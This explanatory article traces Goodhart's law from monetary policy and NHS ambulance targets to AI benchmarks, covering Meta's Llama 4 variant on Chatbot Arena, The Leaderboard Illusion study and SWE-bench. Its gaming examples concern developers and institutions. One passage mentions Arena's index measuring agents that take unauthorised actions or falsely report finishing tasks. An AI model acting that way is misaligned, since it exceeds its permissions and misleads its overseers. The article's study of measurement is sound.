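# How performance measures and standards shape and distort the conduct of AI developers

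## What happens when a measure becomes a target

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that builds artificial intelligence models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Training usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks and receives rewards for good behaviour or correct results. Nobody can judge the finished model's quality or safety by inspecting the billions of numbers inside it, so people who want to compare models or developers have to rely on measurements.

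Customers check AI developers' test scores before choosing a supplier, and rivals check the same scores to see where they stand. Investors treat a high ranking as a reason to invest. Managers inside a company use figures to decide which version of a model to release and which employees to promote. Regulators tie legal duties to measured quantities. Outside raters, many of them academics or non-profit groups, publish grades for safety or openness that journalists then report. Good results can therefore bring a company sales and investment, while bad ones can damage its reputation or prompt regulators to step in.

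The most common instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A standard is a written set of requirements that people can check a product or organisation against. A threshold is a value at which a duty, safeguard or restriction begins to apply. Nearly all of these rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people want but cannot measure directly. For example, a score on a set of programming exercises stands in for usefulness to a working programmer. A proxy becomes a target when someone attaches a reward, a penalty or a reputation to it. Ten cases from the AI industry follow, but social scientists had described the problem, and measured it in a health service, long before chatbot rankings existed.

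### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply. They wanted low inflation but could not control it directly, so each bank chose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these statistical relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed, as he recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he proposed a law, reprinted in Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*: a statistical pattern that has held up so far "will tend to collapse" when someone leans on it to control people's behaviour. He meant it as a passing joke and based it on limited observation.

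Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits that version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). In both versions, a relationship that held while nobody acted on it reflects how people behaved at the time, and using it to control them gives them a reason to behave differently. The popular version leaves out Goodhart's further point that the authority that sets a target also wants to announce a success, and so has a motive to go easy on people it suspects of manipulating the result.

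Donald T. Campbell (2011), an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion in a paper he wrote in the 1970s, which a journal later reprinted. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the temptation to falsify it becomes, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt" the very activities it is meant to monitor.

In Campbell's example of police clearance rates, pressure on the measure corrupted both the number and the justice process. The clearance rate is the proportion of crimes that a police force solves, and some American forces came under heavy pressure to raise it. Officers could do so by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the rate inaccurate. They could also bargain with a burglar caught in the act, who might get a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he agreed to confess to.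 The sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell relied on believed that many of these confessions were false. In Texarkana, a school experiment paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to particular questions on it.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his examples compared voting and census figures from Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions when counting votes and very few when taking the census, yet people distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

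The behaviour in these stories is usually called gaming, which means raising the measured figure while what it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

### Four mechanisms

"Goodhart's law" is used loosely for several different ways a target can fail, not all of which involve gaming. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. Selecting for a high score on an imperfect proxy also selects for luck and error, so the winners' true quality tends to fall short of their scores. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent random noise, both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. A candidate who scores 4 then has an expected true quality of 2. Every inexact measure has this problem.

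In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, if a gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits, someone who learned from milder days how measured wind speed relates to storm damage will misjudge the damage from the worst storms. In causal Goodhart, an intervention by the person in charge changes the link between proxy and goal. An engineer may choose a site for windmills using a good model of local wind speeds and then build so many that they alter the wind.

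Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims, who acts on the proxy or exploits the fact that the person in charge relies on it. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category, along with the story, which they describe as supposed history, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and found that people were breeding the snakes.

These mechanisms often occur together, but they are worth distinguishing because only the adversarial one requires anyone to be gaming the measure. When a company's product disappoints after an excellent test result, the company may have cheated. It may also have tried forty versions and published the one that happened to score best, or the test may have resembled real use only for the weaker models on which its designers had tried it out.

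### Paying for half of a job

A target can also do harm without any dishonesty or measurement error. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, observe that most jobs have several parts, some easier to measure than others. Their example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing.

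An example with invented numbers shows how rewarding a measure can reduce the value of the work. A worker has ten hours to divide between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer cannot. Both are necessary, so the value of the work is the hours on the measured task multiplied by the hours on the unmeasured one. The score is just the hours on the measured task. With five hours on each, the score is 5 and the value is 5 × 5 = 25. When the employer starts to pay according to the score, the worker moves to nine hours on the measured task and one on the other. The score rises by 80 per cent to 9, while the value falls by nearly two thirds to 9 × 1 = 9. If the worker spent all ten hours on the measured task, the score would reach its maximum of 10 and the work would have no value.

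In the model, the burden on the worker depends on total effort, however it is divided between tasks, and pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate multiplied by the measured result. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the work is worth nothing if the unmeasured task gets no attention, and that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Under these conditions, they prove that the best bonus rate is zero. Without a bonus, the worker puts in the willing hours and does not mind how they are split, so the employer can simply ask for a sensible division. With any positive bonus, only time spent on the measured task raises pay, so the worker moves every hour to that task and the work becomes worthless. A fixed wage is therefore best, even for a worker who does not mind risk, and even though the employer has a measure available.

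The argument for a flat wage depends on its assumptions. If work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the case for a bonus gets stronger. An employer also has alternatives to a flat wage. It can pay by the piece and inspect quality closely, or it can split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. A developer with one team and one release date may find it hard to split the work this way.

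### Star ratings and the eight-minute target

Measuring how large these effects are in practice requires comparing a place where a target came with consequences to a similar place where it did not. The United Kingdom made this comparison possible in the early 2000s. Its tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) runs hospitals and ambulances through public bodies called trusts. After devolution, the governments of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland managed their trusts in different ways.

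From 2001 to 2005, the authorities in England rated each hospital trust from zero to three stars every year, under a regime that critics came to call "targets and terror". Ambulance trusts were included from 2002. A few key targets largely decided the rating. Trusts with three stars received public praise and some freedom from supervision, while those with none were "named and shamed". In the first year, the health secretary called the twelve zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

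The hardest key target for ambulance trusts concerned category A calls, which may be immediately life-threatening. Trusts had to reach 75 per cent of them within eight minutes, and a trust that reached fewer than 65 per cent got zero stars. The target had a medical rationale, as officials estimated that meeting it could save as many as 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 each year.

All four UK countries adopted the eight-minute target, but only England attached it to a public ranking. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) used that difference as a natural experiment. In the year before England began rating ambulance trusts, three English trusts met the target and London reached 42 per cent. From 2003 the English average was above 75 per cent. Wales and Scotland were still below 60 per cent in the middle of the decade, and Northern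 Ireland reached 51 per cent in 2005–06.

Wales is the fairest comparison with England because both had a 2001 deadline, while Scotland and Northern Ireland gave their services several years longer. When the Welsh service missed its target, the government lowered the interim goal to 65 per cent in 2004 and 60 per cent a year later, and the service missed those too. Auditors checked whether call classification or funding explained the failures. English classification rules would have changed the number of Welsh category A calls by only 0.6 per cent, and the Welsh service spent more per head than rural services in England.

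A second comparison runs inside England, between calls that counted heavily towards the stars and calls that did not.

| Standard | Place in the star rating | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Lesser target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
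| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Number of English ambulance trusts that met each standard, out of 32 in 2000–01 and 31 afterwards. The last figure in the middle row covers April to September 2004. Source: Bevan and Hamblin.*

If the trusts had simply become better at their work, all three rows should have improved. Only the row that a chief executive could lose his job over did, which is strong evidence that the ranking changed behaviour. This also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that effort shifts to the measured task, although here the unmeasured work mostly stayed the same rather than collapsing.

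In around a third of ambulance trusts, staff had "corrected" the times of late responses so that they appeared to meet the eight-minute target. In an accurate record, the number of responses falls unevenly as the minutes pass, but without a sudden step. Inspectors at the Commission for Health Improvement, then the regulator, therefore looked for a step at eight minutes. They fitted a line to the counts between 7:01 and 8:00, extended it over the next minute, and compared the prediction with the number of calls the trust had recorded there. Some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it.

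The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections could have improved a trust's figure by at most 6 per cent, against gains of up to 20 per cent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the improvement was real. But the estimate covers only one kind of manipulation. Trusts decided for themselves what counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in category A differed fivefold between them. Staff at many trusts alleged that controllers sorted calls by whether an ambulance could get there in time. The inspectors found hard evidence of that only once. In 2006, however, after whistle-blowers at one trust came forward, an audit found inaccurate recording at six of the 31 trusts, and in some cases staff had reclassified a call after the job was done. Wiltshire, one of the worst offenders in the original inspection, was still altering times up to three years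 later, with nearly 600 category A times changed in sixteen months.

Both researchers had worked for the bodies that rated trusts, and Hamblin had done the analysis of altered times himself. This work gave them access to the raw records, and perhaps some sympathy for the scheme.

### What a met target leaves open

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) had been more pessimistic about the same regime. It compared the regime with Soviet planning, which set production targets for factories for some sixty years and provided the classic examples of how targets are gamed.

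Ratchet effects arise when planners base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who expects to stay in the job has good reason not to do too well, so a prudent Soviet director would exceed the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. Threshold effects arise when everyone has the same pass mark. Those below it have to improve, but those above it can do worse without penalty, so performance bunches around the mark. Fixing either problem tends to worsen the other, because a separate target for each manager brings back the ratchet and a common target brings back the bunching. Output distortion means meeting the target while neglecting things that matter but aren't measured. In the best-known Soviet example, from Campbell's paper, a nail factory with a target by weight made only its largest nails, and one with a target by number made only its smallest.

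English hospitals supplied newer examples. One target was for patients to spend no more than four hours in an emergency department, and some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were sure of seeing them in time. Another target limited how long a patient could lie on a trolley before getting a bed, so hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. The worst case was at an eye clinic, where the hospital met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

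Bevan and Hood describe four situations in which a trust would report that it had met its target. The trust may be doing well in all its work, measured or not. It may have done what the target required and neglected the work that nobody measures. It may have reached the figure by means that defeat the target's purpose, as when family doctors who had to see patients within 48 hours in many cases stopped taking bookings for any later date. Or it may have missed the target and hidden this by stretching a definition or making up data. Someone who sees only the figure cannot tell which of these has happened.

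Outside evidence can help show how much of a reported improvement is real. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients were in and out within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they were. The survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients did notice an improvement, but a smaller one than the official record would suggest. Another group of researchers found no link between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

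Evidence like this was found by accident, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Studies that did check for manipulation found it at between 7 and 33 per cent of the trusts they examined. Bevan and Hood suspected that the lack of auditing was itself a form of gaming, in which the people at the top deliberately avoided looking. This is Goodhart's neglected point about authorities that want to announce a success. Because of this problem, Bevan and Hood would not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

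### The case for the targets

Defenders of the regime answer that patients did get treated sooner. Long waits had persisted in the NHS for forty years. By March 2003 hardly anyone on an English waiting list had waited more than twelve months for a planned admission, while the figure was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a 2014 account of Bevan's research by his own university, the London School of Economics, points out that funding rose in all four countries, so money alone cannot explain the gap. It also reports that Scotland later strengthened accountability against its targets and that its performance came to match England's. A university's account of its own professor's influence is hardly neutral, but the Scottish result still matters because it amounts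 to a second test of the same policy.

Bevan and Hamblin go further and argue that people will take a measurement system seriously only if it gives someone a reason to game it. Scottish officials published comparative hospital death rates for years, taking care not to embarrass anyone, and hospital staff rarely used the figures. In an experiment with 24 Wisconsin hospitals, researchers published quality rankings for one group, gave a second group its results privately, and told the rest nothing. The hospitals in the public group made significantly greater efforts to improve. Managers of those that ranked badly were worried about their reputations. Keeping customers was not the motive, since market shares did not change.

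If that is right, the same pressure produces both effort and gaming, so anyone who uses targets to increase effort has to plan for gaming too. According to LSE, targets with sanctions can work where the measure captures something important and is hard to manipulate, but they may do more harm than good where it is only a loose proxy, as in policing. The rule is sensible, but LSE lists ambulance response times among the measures that people cannot easily manipulate, and staff had altered those figures in around a third of trusts.

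More practically, Bevan and Hamblin wanted the government to track, alongside response times, whether ambulances carried defibrillators and how often patients in cardiac arrest got their heartbeat back. If ambulances really were arriving sooner, more of these patients should regain a heartbeat. If response times improved but that rate did not, somebody would have to investigate how the times had been achieved.

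## A public popularity ranking: Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbots produce no result as easy to count as a restored heartbeat, so in 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried asking users to judge them. A visitor to their website, Chatbot Arena, enters any request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote. The operator uses these votes to compile a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score. It has since renamed the site twice, first to LMArena and then to Arena.

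### How votes become a rating

The operator ranks chatbots using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that Arena's *FAQ* likens to the Elo ratings of chess players. Ranking them by share of wins would place a chatbot too high if it happened to meet weak opponents. The method gives each chatbot a positive number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the predicted probability that A wins a vote against B is a / (a + b). With strengths of 3 and 2, A should win 3 / (3 + 2), or 60 per cent, of their contests. A program searches for the strengths that would make the actual votes most likely. Two chatbots can be compared without ever meeting, provided that a chain of shared opponents connects them.

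*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that the published score puts these strengths on the scale used for chess ratings. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a model with a lead of d points should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The lead in the example above is about 70 points. A 100-point lead gives a 64 per cent chance of winning, and a 20-point lead gives 53 per cent. Few people would notice a 20-point difference in their own conversations, but scores are so close that it can move a model several places on the leaderboard.

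Those places became worth a lot of money. In April 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that routinely cite their Arena rank when they launch a model. Investors, journalists and marketing departments together turned the score into a target, without any authority attaching a reward to it as the English health department did with its stars.

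### The Maverick that people could not download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. This put it in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just under Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*. But Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it was not the one people could download.

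The operator responded to complaints by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. In a statement that Willison (2025) preserved, it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and promised that it would tighten its own rules. Meta answered that it experiments with all sorts of variants. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in the company's defence that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. But Meta had not said that the score belonged to a different model from the freely available one, which is what a developer choosing a model would most need to know.

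The downloadable Maverick came 32nd when the operator ranked it. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time.

Presentation explains part of the experimental version's success. Arena's style control correction adds the visible style of an answer to the Bradley-Terry calculation, so that the fitted strengths exclude any advantage voters give to that style. With the correction on, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported, which is still far above 32nd. Either the conversational tuning had also improved the content of the answers, or voters were responding to qualities that the correction did not measure. The rankings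 alone cannot separate these explanations.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the episode with the *Financial Times* in January 2026, as he was leaving to found his own company. He said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he had a new company to promote, but the public record already supported him on Arena. His remarks extend the charge to Meta's other published results.

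### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

At the end of April 2025, a few weeks after the Llama 4 launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of how the whole leaderboard worked. They combined several datasets covering 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose own models compete on the site. They disclosed this and explained that they began the study because one of their models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its commercial rivals.

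The finding that drew the most attention concerned private testing, in which developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see how each one scored, and release whichever they liked. To count these entries, the researchers collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the unnamed models to identify their developer. If a model's answers consistently named the same one, they attributed the model to it. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The counts are approximate, since models can be wrong about their own origin, and the period happened to include a Meta launch.

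Models also differed in how often visitors saw them. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in about 34 per cent of all contests on its busiest day, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3 per cent. Over the whole period, Google received an estimated 19.2 per cent of the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. A group of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them. Developers who serve their own models see every request visitors send to those models, so frequent appearances also give them a large sample of what voters ask.

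The operator had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models contained only 47. It had withdrawn a slightly larger share of open-weight models (about 88 per cent) than of proprietary ones (80 per cent). Withdrawal matters because a retired model's score is based on old requests. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025, and a multilingual model withdrawn early would not have benefited from that change. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through produced a completely different ranking.

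Singh and colleagues then tried private testing themselves. Without telling the operator, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In either case, a developer who published only the better score would have gained several places, and with the identical copies the gain would have been entirely by chance.

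Their other experiment measured the value of Arena's data for training. They trained three copies of a small model identically, except that Arena data made up 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the final training material. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge and an older Llama model as the opponent. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons, while those trained with 30 and 70 per cent won 42.7 and 49.9 per cent. Arena data did not improve the copies' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent respectively.

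Visitors also repeat questions. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. Using live questions therefore only partly protects a ranking from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

### The best of 27

Selective disclosure means measuring many times and publishing only the favourable results. A short calculation shows how much this can raise a score without any improvement in the model.

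Suppose that a developer enters 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1300. Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so the measured scores scatter around 1300. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, any one variant has a 2.3 per cent chance of measuring 1320 or more. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46 per cent. On average, the highest of the 27 results lies 2.0 standard deviations above the true score, so a developer who publishes only the best result can expect to report about 1320 for a model whose true score is 1300. The expected gain grows more slowly as variants are added, from about 6 points with two variants to 15 with ten and 22 with fifty.

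An error of 10 points is realistic. For closely matched models, the standard deviation of a score is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Cohere's identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which fits a standard deviation of around 10. The overstatement is a case of regressional Goodhart, so a developer that tests 27 candidates in good faith and picks the highest scorer will overstate its strength by as much as one that set out to exploit the error.

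New votes gradually correct the overstatement. Suppose the winner earned its 1320 from 1,000 votes before release and then collects 1,000 more. The new votes alone should give a rating of 1300, because the earlier good luck does not carry over. If the operator pools old and new votes, the excess falls from 20 points to 10, and after 9,000 new votes it falls to 2.

In practice, variants also differ in their true scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 10 as well, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the best of the 27 should measure about 28 points above the average. Half of that lead is luck, and the other half reflects voters' real preference for this variant and would remain however many new votes were collected.

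Whether the surviving 14 points represent a better model depends on what voters liked. They may have noticed more accurate answers, but they may also have rewarded length, bullet points or flattery, which new voters with the same tastes would reward again. More votes measure popularity more precisely, but they cannot show that it differs from quality. Approval ratings inside a company's own product have the same problem. Meta deliberately tuned its experimental Maverick for conversation, so chance differences in score among equally good models cannot explain its high rank.

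### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of the study. It rejected the charge of a secret policy because LMArena had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. Those rules, in LMSYS (2024), do say that developers can test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. But LMArena also promised that a future version would state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which seems to concede that the old wording had not made this clear.

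Chatbot Arena's operator responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for, and that large laboratories enter more because they build more. It had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues replied, in effect, that equal permission does little for developers who don't know they have it. Cohere, for example, had tested nothing privately before it began the study.

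The sharpest disagreement was about the size of the advantage. The first version of the study included a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by around 100 points. The operator objected that this result came from drawing random numbers with an arbitrary spread and was unrelated to real votes. The operator's own simulation, which started from Arena data, gave an advantage of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and this shrank towards zero as new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues then revised their simulation to generate individual contests and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them. The revised text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary box in the same version still gives 100 points from ten.

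The remaining gap between 11 and 50 points comes mostly from different choices about what to count. An 11-point gain from 50 equal variants implies a chance error of about 5 points, which is plausible after 3,000 votes. A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies a spread of about 27 points, far too much for chance alone with that many votes, so most of it must come from real differences in how much the variants appeal to voters. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator's technical note, draws the same distinction and treats real differences as harmless, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That defence is fair if voters' preferences define the best model, but if they are a proxy for something else, real differences are more worrying than chance error because they last.

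The operator noted that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the experiment had shown only ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but a developer can exploit that noise when it is free to discard the lower score.

The operator was right that the original study undercounted open models. The study put their share of the leaderboard's data at 8.8 per cent because it left out open-weight families such as Llama, while the operator's figure for all open models was 40.9 per cent. In the revised study, open-weight models account for 29.7 per cent and fully open-source ones for 8.9 per cent, a total of 38.6 per cent, which is close to the operator's figure.

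It also objected that the training experiment had used ArenaHard and an AI judge, so the doubled win rate did not measure performance on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of request, which is Goodhart's original point. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on Arena data learns something specific to Arena, but it provides only a weak basis for estimating how many points that would add to the model's score.

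The operator said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that its published policy explained this.

The operator stressed that it published only the score of the model that a developer released, but this left one objection unanswered. Willison was disappointed that a developer could still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model with the number of variants its developer had tried and the scores of those it had dropped.

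### New rules

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, changed its rules several times in 2025. Under its policy of 27 May (LMArena, 2025), a score was provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised to list retired models publicly and to release all the votes behind the leaderboard. In July it began to give less weight to contests between models that appear often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In September it extended the warning label, now "preliminary", to every model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants.

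Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, contains the rule that responds most directly to the Llama 4 affair. A developer that wants a score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, these terms were still in force in late 2026. The study's main recommendations had been less successful.

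| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Arena gives the results of anonymous tests to the developer in private, and a developer may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quota; Arena reserves the right to retire models |
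| Choose contests that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions, and a weighting corrects for imbalances |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

*Sources: Singh and colleagues; Arena.*

A developer can therefore no longer openly have one model ranked and release another. If it picks the highest-scoring of many variants, that score is partly luck, and new votes reduce the effect of that luck. But it can still test variants privately to find out which one voters like best, and the leaderboard still doesn't show how many it tried.

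### Arena in 2026

The ranking remains influential and has expanded well beyond chat. In June 2026 its operator, Arena, added a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it uses votes and signals from users' sessions, such as whether they download the files an agent produces or have to correct it. Some of these signals were poor proxies at first. One score for "steerability" gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a user's correction, but none for getting the task right the first time, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the definition in September.

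In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished. Several OpenAI models led the first edition, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Developers now have a reason to compete to reduce these failures, and to learn how Arena detects them.

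The operator of Chatbot Arena, once a university project, became a company in April 2025 and raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its income comes from a service, launched in September 2025, that sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of model performance based on its users' activity. The Next Web put its annualised revenue at $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026.

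Some of the companies in the ranking are therefore customers of the company that ranks them. None of the published criticism shows that a payment has changed a model's place, and the public release of votes would make crude favouritism risky. A subtler problem is that Arena ranks models by its visitors' preferences and also sells developers a closer look at those preferences. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as firms whose human workers help developers refine their models.

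## A coding test that became the industry's yardstick: SWE-bench

Arena's scores depend on its visitors' tastes. Code seems to allow a firmer measurement, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) uses this principle to test whether a model can repair real software.

### From bug report to hidden test

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and report bugs. A programmer who fixes a bug submits the change as a pull request, often with new tests to check the fix. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests and were accepted by the project. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and discarded any case in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

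One SWE-bench task concerns SymPy, an algebra library. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as an example of a good task. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and pasted in the error message. The model receives this report and the project's code from before the repair. It must find the fault and write a patch, a file of changes to the code. A grading program then applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. A new test gives kernS the same text and checks that the result is 2x/(x − 1). Older tests, which passed before the repair, check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

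On average, a report in the benchmark is 195 words long, a project's code has 438,000 lines, and the programmers' own repair is 33 lines long. Claude 2, the best of the models Jimenez and colleagues tested, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks.

Some of the tasks were unfair. In one, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that a function ignored a setting named "copy" and asked whether he was missing something. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out. A model that makes the setting work instead will fail, because the hidden test checks for a warning that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words the maintainers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot read.

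### The Verified set

OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark in its safety framework to track how much work its models could do on their own. Unfair tasks would make the models look less capable than they were. In 2024 it had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. They rated problems with the clarity of the report and the fairness of the hidden tests from 0 to 3, with 3 the most severe, and OpenAI discarded any task that received a 2 or a 3 from any reviewer. Reviewers flagged 38.3 per cent of tasks for unclear reports and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject a correct repair. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent. It chose 500 of the rest, including as many of the longest tasks as it could, and published them as SWE-bench Verified along with all the reviewers' ratings.

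A model attempts these tasks using a scaffold, software that lets it open files and run commands. With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o's score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on the new set. Easier tasks may explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if OpenAI had removed tasks that nobody could solve. Most of the remaining tasks were small. Reviewers thought an experienced programmer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500, and more than an hour for only 45. OpenAI also warned that models had probably seen the material in training, since all of it came from public websites.

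### In launch posts and sales decks

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how widely the Verified score spread. OpenAI and Anthropic included it in their headline figures when they released models. Trade journalists repeated it as proof that a model was ready for business use, and suppliers put it in their sales presentations. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a supplier's slides and reorganises a team around the model.

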